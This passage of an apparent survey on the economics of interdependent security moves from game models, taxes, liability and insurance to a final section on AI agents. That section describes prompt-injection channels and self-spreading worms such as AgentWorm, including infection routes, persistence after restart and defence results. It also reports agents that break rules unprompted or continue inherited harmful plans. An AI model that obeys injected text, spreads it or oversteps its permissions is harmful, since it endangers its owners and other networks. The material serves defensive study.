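Shafran also compared two subsidies. Halving the price of protection for everyone raised the share of players who bought it by about 26 percentage points. Giving two of the seven players free protection raised the share among the other five by only about 6 points, and this effect was not statistically clear in every analysis. This was a weak test of tipping, because two players were too few to form a critical coalition. Protection was worthwhile for each of the other five only if at least three of the remaining four also bought it. A fair test would have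 subsidised five players, so that the other two would gain by buying protection too.

### Misjudged probabilities

People also tend to overestimate small probabilities and underestimate large ones. A formula by the economist Drazen Prelec describes this distortion. A true probability $p$ feels like

$$w(p) = \exp\left[-(-\ln p)^{\theta}\right],$$

where $\theta$ is between 0 and 1. At $\theta = 1$, people judge probabilities correctly, and lower values mean more distortion. Suppose $\theta = 0.5$ and the true probability is 1%. Then $-\ln 0.01$ is 4.61, its square root is 2.15, and $e^{-2.15}$ is about 0.12, so a 1% chance feels like 12%. A 90% chance feels like 72%.

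People who overestimate a risk can still spend too little on preventing it, because their spending depends on how much safer they think each extra unit of protection makes them. In the earlier total-effort game, where a failure costs each player 10, players who judge probabilities correctly invest 2.30 in total, while players with $\theta = 0.5$ invest only 1.76. Those players think the probability of failure is 27% when it is really 17%, but they also underestimate how much further protection would reduce it. If a failure costs each player 1,000, the same distortion makes them invest too much, 21.8 instead of 6.9. Hota and Sundaram also found that distortion can raise investment in the epidemic game.

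Distortion can also lead players to invest in the wrong place. *Behavioral and Game-Theoretic Security Investments in Interdependent Systems Modeled by Attack Graphs* (Abdallah, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2020) studies players who each protect several linked assets. An attack graph maps the steps an attacker can take to reach a target. The attacker must get through every link on a path and chooses the path most likely to succeed. Investing $x$ in a link cuts the attacker's chance of getting through it to $e^{-x}$.

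Suppose all paths to the target share their first and last links but split into two branches in between, each with two links. A defender with a budget of 3 should spend it all on the first and last links, because money spent there protects both branches. The attack then succeeds with probability $e^{-3}$, or 5.0%.

A defender with $\theta = 0.5$ who misjudges each link separately puts 1 unit into each of the shared links and 0.25 units into each of the four branch links. The first small investment in an unprotected link seems to achieve more than it does, because a small drop from certainty feels large. Each path has only 2.5 units of protection, and the attack succeeds 8.2% of the time.

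Abdallah and colleagues prove that games with several such defenders always have an equilibrium, and sometimes more than one. They also show that a defender who judges probabilities correctly can benefit when others misjudge them, presumably because the others spread their money around and some of it protects shared links.

Abdallah, Woods and colleagues (2020), in *BASCPS*, tested these predictions on 145 students. Each student divided 24 units of protection among the links of a network, and played ten rounds on each of two networks. Students received \$5 plus \$7.50 for each network they had successfully defended in a randomly chosen round (Abdallah, Khalil and colleagues, 2020, *MORSHED*).

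The first network had one link that every path crossed, and the best choice was to put all 24 units there. About 27% of the students did so. The second network had a cross-link that should have received no units, even from a defender who distorted probabilities. Only 29% left it unprotected.

Prelec's formula can't fully explain the students' choices. In the first network, even extreme distortion would leave about 8 units on the shared link, but some students put fewer than 5 there. Abdallah and colleagues add a second bias, a tendency to spread money over all the options, and suspect that the students who put the least on the shared link were following some other rule.

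Practice helped only a little. Over the ten rounds, the average investment in the shared link rose by about one unit. About 32% of the students improved, 41% showed no learning and 27% got worse. Their only feedback was whether the attack had succeeded, which was a poor indication of whether they had divided the money well.

Each student defended a network alone, so the experiment measured errors of judgement but not how defenders influence each other. Abdallah and colleagues studied that influence by simulating an energy system with two operators. When the number of links between the operators' networks rose from 2 to 12, total losses grew sixfold if both operators judged probabilities correctly and about thirteenfold if both distorted them at $\theta = 0.6$. The additional links gave operators who distorted probabilities more places to waste money. When one operator held only a fifth of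 the total budget, letting the operators spend on each other's networks cut losses by more than 80%, whether or not they distorted probabilities.

Professionals may not do much better than students. Abdallah and colleagues cite a review of 13 studies that compared the two. Nine found no difference in behaviour, and only one found that professionals came closer to the theory. But the review didn't cover tests of security staff on attack graphs, and companies often have software to help with these decisions.

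### Losses at other firms

Incident data can show whether a compromise at one organization does substantial harm to others. In June 2017, attackers hid the NotPetya malware in an update to M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian accounting program. The malware spread through the networks of multinationals with operations in Ukraine, including the shipping company Maersk, and disrupted their business around the world.

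In *Pirates without Borders* (2023), Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva measured the effect on these companies' customers. They compared the change in the customers' profits with the change over the same period at similar firms that had no affected supplier (a method called difference-in-differences). They found that the supply chain amplified the initial drop in profits about fourfold. Customers with fewer alternative suppliers lost more.

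These customers lost money because a supplier stopped operating, whether or not the malware reached them, so their own antivirus software couldn't have prevented the loss. The estimate may overstate the loss to the whole economy, since some of the comparison firms may have gained business that the customers lost.

Losses can also spread from a customer to its suppliers. In October 2025 the Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British body that grades cyber incidents by their economic impact, estimated that an attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover had cost the UK £1.9 billion and affected more than 5,000 organisations, many of them suppliers that depended on the carmaker's production. The cost estimate comes from a model of the disruption, so it is less direct evidence than a comparison of firms' actual profits.

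We can't tell from either estimate whether the firms had spent too little on security. If the total harm is four times a firm's own loss, a firm that ignores everyone else counts only a quarter of the benefit of preventing an attack. But it underinvests only if some further measure would have cost less than the harm it prevented. To know that, we would need the measure's price and its effect on the chance of an attack. The firm may also bear some of its customers' losses itself, by compensating them or losing their business. Few studies observe these investment decisions, so the claim that real firms underinvest is mostly inferred from the size of the losses they pass on.

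## Changing the incentives: taxes, liability, standards, audits and insurance

Players protect too little when they ignore the losses they cause others. A government, court, trade association or insurer can correct this by changing what each player pays, for example through a tax, damages or a lower premium. The remedy works if players who minimise their new costs choose the socially optimal level of protection.

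### Taxes and subsidies

The standard remedy in economics is to tax each player an amount equal to the harm it passes on to others. In the two-airline game, with $p = 0.1$, $q = 0.2$ and $L = 1000$, an airline that doesn't screen raises the other's expected loss by 200 if the other screens and by 180 if the other doesn't.

Suppose the government charges any airline that doesn't screen 200 a trip. Screening is then worth 280 to an airline whose partner doesn't screen and 300 to one whose partner does. So both airlines screen whenever it costs less than 280, which is exactly when screening is best for the two together. If screening costs between 280 and 300, there are two equilibria, and the cheaper one is for neither to screen. At $c = 150$, both airlines screen, so neither pays the tax and each bears a cost of 150 instead of 280.

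Heal and Kunreuther calculate a different tax, the smallest one that makes an airline screen even if it expects no other airline to do so. If $X$ is the expected loss from other airlines' bags, this tax is

$$t^* = \max\{0,\; c - p(L - X)\}.$$

With two airlines it is 15 at $c = 95$ and 70 at $c = 150$. With ten airlines and $c = 95$ it is 13.3. (The working paper uses thresholds of 81.4 and 81.6 in different places, but the formula gives 81.7.)

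The two taxes require different information. To set the smallest effective tax, the government must know what screening costs and check that it is worthwhile. At $c = 400$, a tax of 320 would make both airlines screen and leave each of them 120 worse off than if neither did. To set a tax equal to the harm passed on, the government needs only $q$ and $L$, because the airlines compare the tax with their own costs, but $q$ is usually the hardest number to estimate.

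Heal and Kunreuther note that a subsidy for screening changes an airline's choice in the same way as a tax on not screening. But the government has to pay out when a subsidy works, so a government with little money may prefer to subsidise only a critical coalition.

Subsidies may have to be very large. In the total-effort game with 100 players, where each player loses 10 in a failure, a player receives only 1% of the benefit of its effort, so the subsidy that produces the optimum covers 99% of the price. This subsidy costs 6.8 in total and reduces the combined cost, including the subsidy, from 102 to 7.9. According to Heal and Kunreuther, buyers of the hidden car-tracking device that Ayres and Levitt studied receive less than 10% of its benefit to society. By the same reasoning, the right subsidy would cover more than 90% of the device's price.

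In a large network, a regulator can rarely trace the harm that one firm passes on. La shows that under some conditions the regulator can infer it from the losses the firm itself suffers. In his model, let $\rho$ be the probability that an attack on a randomly chosen neighbour succeeds, and let $g(\rho)$ be the average number of attacks a player receives from each neighbour. A player with $d$ links, whose protection lets a share $r$ of attacks through, has expected losses from its neighbours of

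$$d\,g(\rho)\,r\,L .$$

When a player protects itself better, fewer of the attacks it receives succeed, and it sends fewer attacks to others. A selfish player counts only its own savings. La proves that players reach the optimum if they act as though each neighbour sent $g(\rho) + \rho\,g'(\rho)$ attacks instead of $g(\rho)$. The added term represents the harm to others.

If $g(\rho)$ is proportional to $\rho^b$, the added term is $b$ times $g(\rho)$, so the right tax is $b$ times the player's own expected losses from attacks passed on by neighbours. A higher $b$ means that attacks increase more sharply as neighbours become more vulnerable. La's numerical examples use $b = 1.1$ and $b = 2$. A player with expected losses of 40 from attacks passed on by neighbours would pay 44 if $b = 1.1$ and 80 if $b = 2$.

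The tax on victims of attacks works because a player's own losses are a good guide to the harm it causes others. The same protection stops a player from catching an infection and from passing it on, and players with more links both receive and send more attacks. Losses would be a poor guide if some players lost little when infected but endangered others who would lose a lot. La assumes that every player loses the same amount from an infection.

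The regulator must still estimate $b$ and separate losses caused by neighbours from those caused by direct attacks. La notes that for hubs, or in a densely connected network, most attacks come from neighbours, so $b$ times a player's total losses may be close enough. A tax on losses would also give firms a reason to hide them. Laszka and colleagues say firms already under-report security incidents for economic and privacy reasons.

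All these taxes assume that one player's protection makes others safer. If protection diverts attackers to other players, the regulator should discourage it instead.

### Liability

Liability makes a player pay for harm after it happens, so the government doesn't need to estimate $q$ in advance. If an airline had to pay $L$ whenever one of its bags destroyed another airline's aircraft, its expected payment would equal the expected harm it causes other airlines.

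The main difficulty with liability is proof. Heal and Kunreuther point out that investigators may not be able to tell whether a bomb was in a transferred bag or in one of the airline's own. As of 2002, they knew of no case in which one party had been liable to another for failing to invest in protection. They also cite a New York ruling that a person who negligently starts a fire is liable to the owner of the building where it starts, but not to the owners of buildings it spreads to.

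When several players share one system, a court also has to decide who should pay. For total-effort systems, Varian recommends making the player with the lowest cost of reducing the risk liable for everyone else's losses. In the earlier example, effort costs player B half as much as player A, but without intervention A does all the work and the total cost is 4.25.

If B has to pay A's loss of 20 as well as bearing its own loss of 5, B has 25 at stake and supplies 3.91 units of effort. A supplies none. This is the optimum, with a total cost of 2.46. (Varian prints the liability payment with a plus sign, which would make it a reward for failure. His results require a minus sign.)

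It makes no difference here whether B pays A or the state. If A receives the payment, A loses nothing from a failure and has no reason to make an effort, but A should make no effort at the optimum anyway. Varian warns that this result is delicate. If damages exceed the real loss, a player may want to be harmed, and a large failure could bring many plaintiffs who each seek as much as they can get.

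The rule also assumes that players know which of them can avoid the harm most cheaply. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa show in *Least-Cost Avoidance* that players may take too little care when they can't see each other's costs. Suppose A and B each think there is a 50% chance that the court will hold them liable for the full 25. Each then has an expected 12.5 at stake, so B supplies 3.22 units instead of 3.91, and the probability of failure doubles from 2% to 4%.

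In a weakest-link system, making one firm liable for all losses can leave the system with no protection. Suppose two firms each lose 10 if a shared system fails and pay 1 per unit of effort. The optimum is 2.30 units of effort each. If firm 1 must cover all the losses, firm 2 loses nothing when the system fails, so it makes no effort. The lowest effort is then zero, and the system fails whatever firm 1 does.

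Varian's solution is a negligence rule under which the court sets a standard of care at the optimal level, and a firm that falls short must pay the other's losses if the system fails. If firm 2 meets the standard and firm 1 does not, firm 1 stands to lose 20 if the system fails. Extra effort then saves firm 1 more than it costs until firm 1 reaches the standard of 2.30. It has no reason to go further, because firm 2's effort would then be the lowest.

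In this example, the rule eliminates the worse equilibria, although Varian says that many equilibria remain and that the standard helps by giving players a natural level to agree on. If neither firm makes any effort, each loses 10, and the damages they owe each other cancel out. A firm that spent 2.30 to meet the standard would owe nothing and still receive 10 from the other, so its cost would fall from 10 to 2.30. At any other shared level of effort below the standard, each firm bears a cost of at least 3.30 and would also do better to meet the standard.

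The rule can still leave some players worse off. In the earlier weakest-link example with one high-cost player, a standard set at the optimal level would make that player comply, since otherwise it would be liable for everyone's losses. Its total cost would rise, though by much less than the others would save. The court would also need to know every player's costs to set the standard. Under strict liability, where a player pays for the harm it causes however careful it was, the court needs to know only who caused the harm and how large it was.

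### Standards and audits

A regulator can also require a set level of protection in advance. In the two-airline game at $c = 95$, each airline wants to screen if the other does, so a mandate works if each expects the other to comply. At $c = 150$, an airline saves 50 a trip by cheating, so the expected fine must exceed 50. If inspectors check one trip in ten, the fine itself must exceed 500. Above $c = 280$, a mandate costs the airlines more than it saves them.

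Requiring the same effort from everyone suits weakest-link systems, where extra effort by one player is wasted, but suits total-effort systems less well. For players A and B, the best equal standard is 1.75 units each, which lowers the total cost from 4.25 to 3.38. The optimum is 2.46, and the equal standard misses it because A's effort costs twice as much as B's.

Heal and Kunreuther give as examples building codes and the US Congress's requirement, introduced after the attacks of September 2001, that airlines screen all checked bags. They also suggest requiring airlines to screen only the bags they transfer to other airlines. In their model, this would eliminate the indirect risk. Each airline could then decide whether to screen its other bags, since those could endanger only its own aircraft.

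An industry association can sometimes enforce a standard without the government. Heal and Kunreuther propose that members of the International Air Transport Association refuse transferred bags from any airline that doesn't screen. This would protect the members, and the other airline would lose its transfer business. At $c = 150$, the threat would be enough to make it screen if that business were worth more than 50 a trip. The association's members already applied a similar rule to prices, accepting other airlines' tickets only if the fares followed the association's agreements.

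*Security Audits Revisited* (Böhme, 2012) studies audits, which let a player prove that it has protection. Whether this proof helps depends on the game.

- In the two-airline game at $c = 95$, one audit is enough. If airline 1 proves that it screens, airline 2 wants to screen too, and airline 1 pays 105 instead of 280.
- At $c = 150$, audits help only if they are mutual. If airline 1 alone screens and pays for an audit, airline 2 still won't screen, and airline 1's expected cost rises from 280 to 360. But if the two airlines sign a contract to screen and each pays for an audit to prove it, each bears a cost of 160.
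- If attackers can read the audit results, audits may do harm. In the earlier game with ten firms, published audits would show attackers which firms to avoid. That would make possible the wasteful equilibrium in which all ten buy protection, and the firms would have to pay for the audits as well.

All three cases assume the auditor tells the truth. Laszka and colleagues note that developers of security products hire their own certifiers, so products of questionable quality get certified.

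### Schemes that players can refuse

Taxes, court judgments and mandates are compulsory, but members of a network could also agree to invest more in security and share the cost. Even if they were willing, nobody would know the optimal level of investment, because each member's costs and losses are private information.

Naghizadeh and Liu (2013), in *Closing the Price of Anarchy Gap in the Interdependent Security Game*, designed a mechanism that finds the optimum anyway:

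1. The regulator arranges the players in a notional circle. Each player proposes how much every player should invest and a price for each player's investment.
2. Each player must invest the average of the amounts proposed for it.
3. For each unit of every player's investment, a player pays the difference between the prices proposed by the next two players in the circle. If the difference is negative, it receives money. Its own price proposals don't affect this part of its bill.
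4. A player also pays a penalty if its proposed investments differ from those of the next player. The penalty is larger if the player proposed high prices. A further adjustment makes everyone's payments add up to zero.

Every equilibrium of this scheme is optimal. A player can avoid the penalty by proposing prices of zero, and it can move the average to any level by exaggerating its proposals. If it chooses not to move the average, the average must already minimise its own cost plus its payment. In equilibrium this is true of every player, so the average also minimises the sum of all their costs and payments. The payments cancel out, so the average minimises the total cost.

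Naghizadeh and Liu don't explain how players would reach this equilibrium, and they leave open whether repeated rounds of proposals would lead to it. In a game with a hundred firms, each firm would have to propose a hundred investments and a hundred prices.

In *A Tale of Two Mechanisms*, Naghizadeh and Liu call this the Externality mechanism and compare it with another, the Pivotal mechanism. They differ in what players pay in equilibrium:

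- **Externality mechanism:** each player pays for every unit of investment in the network, including its own, at the value to that player of the last unit. It then gets back the cost of its own investment. Payments add up to zero.
- **Pivotal mechanism:** each player pays the amount by which its joining raises the others' total costs, or receives the amount by which it lowers them. A player therefore keeps the whole joint saving that results from its joining, and never loses by taking part.

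In the five-player star, a failure costs each player 10 and effort costs 1 per unit. At the optimum, the centre invests 3.91, the outer players invest nothing, and each player has an expected loss of 0.20.

If one outer player refuses to join, the other four still want the centre to invest 3.69. The player that refused invests nothing and has an expected loss of only 0.25. If the centre refuses, it invests 2.30 for its own benefit and bears a total cost of 3.30.

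| | Cost if it refuses | Cost if it joins, before payments | Pivotal payment | Externality payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | 3.30 | 4.11 | receives 3.20 | receives 3.13 |
| Each outer player | 0.25 | 0.20 | pays 0.02 | pays 0.78 |
| Scheme's balance | – | – | loses 3.11 | 0 |

Every player wants to join under the Pivotal mechanism, but someone outside the network has to provide 3.11 to fund it. Under the Externality mechanism, the payments balance and each player bears a cost of 0.98, but an outer player would rather refuse to join and bear only 0.25.

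No other set of payments solves this problem. The centre needs at least 0.81 to join, but the four outer players will pay at most 0.05 each, or 0.20 in total, so the shortfall is at least 0.61. With $n$ players it is at least $\ln n - 1$, so the problem arises in any star with three or more players.

All five players would still be better off with the Externality mechanism than with no scheme, under which the centre would invest 2.30 and each outer player would have an expected loss of 1.00. But an outer player deciding whether to join compares 0.98 if it joins with 0.25 if it stays out, because the scheme would continue among the others. By contrast, when a provider can withhold a good, such as transmission power in a communication network, a player that refuses to pay gets nothing.

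Naghizadeh and Liu conclude that no scheme of payments can guarantee the optimum, a balanced budget and willing participation in every security game. (The 2013 paper had tried to show that staying out can pay, but its numerical condition implies that a player on its own would choose a negative level of effort. The star avoids this problem.)

A second proof uses a smoothed version of the weakest-link game, in which the lowest effort counts most but not exclusively. It is weaker than the star proof because the conflict depends on how closely the smoothed game approximates the exact one. With the smoothing parameter set to 5, the conflict appears once there are ten players, but with a value of 20, it takes 926 players. In the exact game with identical players, the optimum is already an equilibrium, so no payments are needed.

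All three goals can be compatible if refusing to join would leave a player much worse off. Naghizadeh and Liu simulated ten players, eight of whom relied mainly on their own effort. The other two got only a tenth as much protection from their own effort as from the same amount of someone else's. If one of these two refused to join, there was an equilibrium in which it had to invest so much that everyone else stopped investing. It would pay a lot to avoid this, so the Pivotal mechanism ran a surplus. The Externality mechanism also attracted all ten players if the eight were self-reliant enough to keep investing outside the scheme. When Naghizadeh and Liu raised the effectiveness of the two players' own effort from 0.1 to 0.9, either could refuse and free-ride, and the Pivotal mechanism ran a deficit.

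In another set of simulations, the deficit shrank as players depended less on each other. But the mechanisms were also less useful then, because players invested closer to the optimum without them.

### Insurance

An insurer that can see whether customers have protection can charge less to those who do. A fair premium equals the expected loss. In the two-airline game, if airline 2 screens, airline 1's fair premium is 100 without screening and zero with it. The discount of 100 equals the expected loss that airline 1 would avoid by screening if it were uninsured. Fair premiums therefore preserve the incentive to screen but don't strengthen it, so neither airline screens at $c = 150$.

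Heal and Kunreuther explain that an insurer normally pays for its own customer's losses, whoever caused them. If airline 1 screens, some of the savings go to airline 2's insurer, so airline 1's insurer has no reason to offer a discount for them. A single insurer covering both airlines would receive all the savings and could offer a larger discount. (Heal and Kunreuther say that everyone would then invest if $c$ is below $pL$, which is 100 here. In fact, the insurer would want both airlines to screen at any cost below 280.)

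A single insurer can face the same participation problem as the schemes in the star. Suppose it covers ten airlines and wants them all to screen at $c = 150$. An airline that refuses cover and doesn't screen has an expected loss of only 100, because the other nine screen, so the insurer would have to pay each airline 50 to keep all ten. If cover were compulsory, each airline could pay the full 150 and still be better off than if none of them screened, which would cost it 265. This is an argument for the social insurance that Heal and Kunreuther mention, as long as every airline has to take part.

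La summarises related work by Hofmann and by Zhao and colleagues. Hofmann found that a monopoly insurer can be more efficient than competing insurers, and might reach the optimum by charging customers different premiums. Zhao and colleagues studied firms that outsource their security. Like a monopoly insurer, the security provider can take into account the effects on all its customers, but firms have an incentive to hire it only when there are few firms. We would expect this if firms in a large group can free-ride by not hiring the provider.

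Insurance can also weaken protection if the insurer can't see what its customers do, a problem economists call moral hazard. At $c = 50$, both airlines would screen without insurance. With full cover at a premium that doesn't depend on screening, an airline gains nothing by screening, so neither screens. The insurer then has to charge each airline 280 to cover its expected losses.

The insurer can limit moral hazard by leaving customers with part of the loss. If it covers a share $k$ of the loss, screening saves an airline $80(1-k)$ when the other airline doesn't screen. At $c = 50$, screening is worthwhile whatever the other airline does only if $k$ is below 37.5%, so the airlines would have to bear most of the risk they wanted to insure.

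Hidden differences between customers cause another problem, adverse selection. Suppose half of all firms have expected losses of 50 and the other half 150, but the insurer can't tell them apart. A single premium would have to be 100 to cover average losses. If the safer firms find that too expensive and leave, only the riskier ones remain and the premium rises to 150.

Pre-screening, in which the insurer inspects a firm before setting its premium, can reduce both problems even if the inspection is imperfect. Suppose a firm with full cover gets a discount of 100 if it passes, and protection costs 50. If protected firms always pass, buying protection is worthwhile as long as the inspection catches more than half of the unprotected firms. A firm could still drop its protection after the contract starts, so the insurer may need to check again during the contract. Competing insurers that use pre-screening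 would still base their discounts only on their own customers' losses.

Insurance also works less well when many customers suffer losses at once. Suppose an insurer covers 100 firms, each with a 10% chance a year of losing 1,000. If the losses are independent, claims average 10,000 a year and almost never exceed 20,000. If all 100 firms run the same flawed software and fail together, claims still average 10,000 a year but reach 100,000 one year in ten. The insurer would need another 80,000 in reserve to cover such a year. If holding reserves costs 10% a year, this adds 80 to each firm's fair premium of 100.

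Laszka and colleagues note that attackers tailor their methods to the products of dominant software companies, which makes simultaneous failures more likely. Losses also coincide when failures spread from one firm to another. La reports that Ogut and colleagues found that interdependence tends to reduce firms' incentives both to invest in security and to buy insurance, and that catastrophic joint losses could cause the insurance market to fail.

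## How compromise passes between AI agents

The players in the earlier models are airlines, firms or computer users. Many of them now run AI agents, which are software systems that use a language model to plan and take actions such as sending messages, editing files or placing orders. The player is still the person or firm that decides how to protect the agent. The main change is how a failure can spread. An AI agent acts on text from many sources, so an attacker may only need to get text into its input that makes it follow the attacker's instructions. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

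### Six channels

*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) examines 15 academic designs for trading agents and lists six channels through which one compromised agent can affect others.

| Channel | Example | Does harm require the receiving agent to be compromised? |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | One agent passes an attacker's instructions to another | Yes |
| Shared memory and tools | A later session reads a planted entry | Yes |
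| Shared inputs | Many agents read the same false headline | No |
| A common model | Many agents make the same mistake | No |
| A shared environment | One agent's sales lower the price that others see | No |
| People | A lawyer files a brief with a citation that an AI system made up | No |

(They write that two channels need no compromised receiver, but their table marks these four.)

An owner can try to make an agent ignore outsiders' instructions, which helps when an attack must compromise the agent to cause harm. It doesn't help when an agent sells because the price has fallen, since the agent is acting on accurate data and doing what its owner wants. The owner can lose money even though the agent wasn't compromised, just as some firms lost money in the NotPetya attack because a supplier stopped operating. Protection in such cases has to act on the channel, for example by halting trading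 or checking where a headline came from.

The table simplifies the division. A compromised agent can send a false report that contains no instructions, and an agent that acts on the report will do harm even though it is working correctly. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 197 works on the security of systems with several AI agents, even cites a study in which reports that were each true led a group to a false conclusion. A compromise can also spread more easily when agents use the same model, because an injection that works on one will probably work on the others. Twelve of the 15 trading designs use models from the GPT-4 family.

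Running agents on different models gives only limited protection, because different models can make the same mistakes. Wang and Saxena cite a comparison of more than 350 language models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

Messages, shared memory and shared environments make AI agents' security interdependent. A common model or a shared news feed does not do so in itself, just as two firms' security is not interdependent merely because they run the same flawed software.

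Shared tools and credentials can turn a small compromise into a serious one. An agent with few permissions may pass an outsider's request to an agent with more, and each handoff can look legitimate. Testing the agents one at a time would not reveal this vulnerability. In one experiment that Wang and Saxena cite, web content led groups of agents to run an attacker's code in 58% to 90% of trials, even when no agent was susceptible to prompt injection on its own.

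Shared memory lets a compromise outlast the message that caused it. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, describes agents that write reusable skills for later tasks and copy a planted pattern into the new skills. Monitoring the messages between agents would not reveal this spread. The survey presents this as a result from one five-round test, not as proof that such patterns spread everywhere.

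Wang and Saxena studied how compromise spreads through a shared environment, in this case a market. They recorded how three language models traded after a fake headline, then simulated a market of agents that made the same decisions. All three models sold their entire positions. With 400 agents, the headline crashed the market in every run. When each agent traded on its own schedule, at intervals of one to ten minutes, the market crashed in 13% of runs with 400 agents and 97% with 600.

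The agents could also do damage without a false headline. When a simulated crash began elsewhere, 400 agents using a model that sells when prices fall deepened the drop from 9.2% to 17.3%. Automatic halts and loss limits that did not depend on the language model removed both effects. These results show that harm can pass between agents that nobody has compromised, but the number of agents required depends on the simulated market.

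### From the first worms to AgentWorm

Researchers built the first worms for AI agents in 2024. Morris II hid a self-copying instruction in an email. When an email assistant retrieved the email, it leaked data and forwarded the instruction to other assistants. Agent Smith placed one manipulated image in the memory of one agent in a simulated population of up to a million, and the image spread to almost all of them through conversations between pairs of agents. Prompt Infection made the agents in a single system pass a malicious instruction to each other.

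In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested a worm on OpenClaw, an open-source framework for running AI agents that connect to messaging services and can control tools on a computer. According to the OpenClaw project's own data from April 2026, more than 40,000 copies of the framework were active. The researchers ran the real software on a private network and tested each combination of five language models, three routes of infection and three kinds of harmful action 50 times, for a total of 2,250 trials.

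A trial counted as a success only if the infection persisted in the agent's settings, carried out its harmful action after a restart, and passed itself on. This happened in 63% of trials.

| Model | Web page | Add-on skill | Direct message | All routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-M2.5 | 66% | 91% | 96% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73% | 89% | 71% | 78% |
| GLM-5 | 39% | 90% | 39% | 56% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 42% | 87% | 39% | 56% |
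| Kimi-K2.5 | 37% | 53% | 31% | 40% |
| Average | 51% | 82% | 55% | 63% |

The most effective route was the add-on skill, a package that extends what an agent can do. GLM-5 and Nemotron-3-Super resisted most attacks through web pages and messages but nearly always accepted an infected skill.

Persistence also helped the attacker. The worm could try each target up to three times, and the average success rate was 46% after the first attempt. (Zhang and colleagues say that success did not depend on the harmful action. But the rates ranged from 57% to 69% over 750 trials each, which is too large a difference to put down to chance.)

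The researchers also followed 90 chains of infection for up to five hops. Chains averaged 4.8 hops through skills, 4.1 through web pages and 3.0 through messages. Skills and web pages carry an exact copy of the attack, but agents reword messages as they pass them on, which gradually weakens the instructions. These chains appear to have used the default model, Minimax-M2.5, which was the easiest to infect, so chains on the other models would probably be shorter.

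A reworded attack can be harder to detect for defences that look for copied text. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) examines whether instructions still work on later agents after their wording changes.

Zhang and colleagues compared several defences on four of the models. Without any defence, the worm succeeded 65% of the time.

- **Written warnings** in the agent's instructions lowered this to 55%, 53% or 37%, depending on how specific they were. The most specific told the agent never to change its own settings at the request of a message, web page or skill.
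- **Blocking commands** stopped the harmful actions, but the infection still persisted in 75% of trials and spread in 70%.
- **Isolation**, which confines the agent's tools to a temporary environment, lowered success to zero.

The zero for isolation follows from the design, because changes made in the temporary environment never reach the agent's permanent settings. The result holds only if an attacker can't break out of that environment.

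Blocking commands protects the owner from the tested actions but barely changes the danger to others. A selfish owner might stop there, because, like an airline in the basic game that prevents explosions on other airlines' aircraft, the owner would gain nothing from protecting others. Isolation prevents an agent from catching this worm or passing it on, so it works like complete protection. Written warnings are closer to the weak protection in Lelarge's model, where a protected player can still be infected.

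Zhang and colleagues also adapted the attack to Hermes Agent, a separately developed framework, where it succeeded in 57% of 60 trials with Minimax-M2.5, compared with 91% for the skill route on OpenClaw. Better design can therefore make infection less likely without preventing it.

### How far an infection might spread

Zhang and colleagues combined their success rates with the SIS process from the epidemic games and assumed that each infected agent contacts five others per cycle. With success rates of 40% to 84%, one agent would initially infect 2.0 to 4.2 others per cycle. They call this $R_0$, but the usual reproduction number is the total number of infections that one case causes before it recovers.

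If owners clean 5% of infected agents per cycle, the model settles with 95% to 97% of agents infected. If they clean 50%, it settles at 37% to 58%. To end the infection, they would have to clean 67% per cycle for the most resistant AI model and 81% for the least resistant.

The number of contacts and both cleaning rates are assumptions, and the paper doesn't give the length of a cycle. At the average success rate, the infection dies out with one contact per cycle and a 50% cleaning rate. Zhang and colleagues expect real infections to spread more slowly than the tests suggest, because other messages would compete for an agent's attention, people might notice odd requests, and some owners change the default settings.

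The same formula shows that warnings barely reduce infection when cleaning is slow. Suppose every owner adopted the most effective written warning, which lowers the worm's success rate from 65% to 37%. The share of infected agents would fall from 96.5% to 95.1% at a cleaning rate of 5%, and from 52% to 34% at a cleaning rate of 50%.

Wang and Saxena instead ask whether a single compromised agent starts an outbreak at all. Suppose that $k$ agents read its output and each becomes compromised and passes the attack on with probability $s$. On average it compromises $ks$ others, and an outbreak is possible only if this is above 1. The probability $x$ that the chain eventually dies out is the smallest solution of

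$$x = (1-s+sx)^k.$$

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) derives the same kind of threshold for a random network.

Wang and Saxena take $s$, the chance that an agent follows injected instructions it reads, from published tests of prompt injection. The most resistant model in one benchmark, Claude Opus 4.6, followed injected instructions 10.7% of the time. At that rate, the chance of an outbreak is 14% if ten agents read each message and 85% if twenty do. Limiting how many agents read each message can therefore reduce the risk as much as making the model harder to fool.

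But those tests measured only whether an agent followed an instruction, not whether it passed the instruction on. If only half the compromised agents passed it on, the chance of an outbreak with twenty readers would fall from 85% to about 13%. Wang and Saxena acknowledge that their rates are upper reference points.

### Failures that begin without an attacker

An agent may also break rules without any attacker telling it to. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, ask how such a failure could spread, prompted partly by the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face. Their account has three parts:

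- **Mutation:** an agent begins to act unsafely during a legitimate task.
- **Contagion:** another agent receives the unsafe plan and continues it.
- **Recovery:** an affected agent corrects itself, or somebody isolates or resets it.

The infection is in the text an agent is working from, so the underlying model doesn't change. A session, meaning one run of an agent, can be susceptible, exposed, infected or recovered, and a recovered session can be infected again.

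Even rare mutations become likely in a large system. If an agent goes wrong once in 10,000 decisions and the decisions are independent, the chance of at least one failure in 10,000 decisions is 63%. What happens next depends on

$$R_0 = d\,q,$$

where $d$ is the average number of handoffs an infected session makes before it recovers, and $q$ is the chance that a session that receives the unsafe plan adopts it. If $R_0$ is 0.8, one failure leads to five infected sessions on average, including the first. Above 1, a large cascade becomes possible. Making mutations rarer reduces the number of possible starting points but does not lower $R_0$.

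Wu and colleagues tested contagion with 20 scenarios, such as approving a software release or handling medical information. A version of Qwen with weakened safeguards began each harmful task and stopped just before the harmful action. The tested model then received this history as its own earlier work, with an instruction to continue. For comparison, each model also received an ordinary task and a direct request to do the same harm. The table shows how often each model carried out the harmful action.

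| Model | Ordinary task | Direct request | Inherited work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 5% | 40% | 85% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0% | 10% | 40% |
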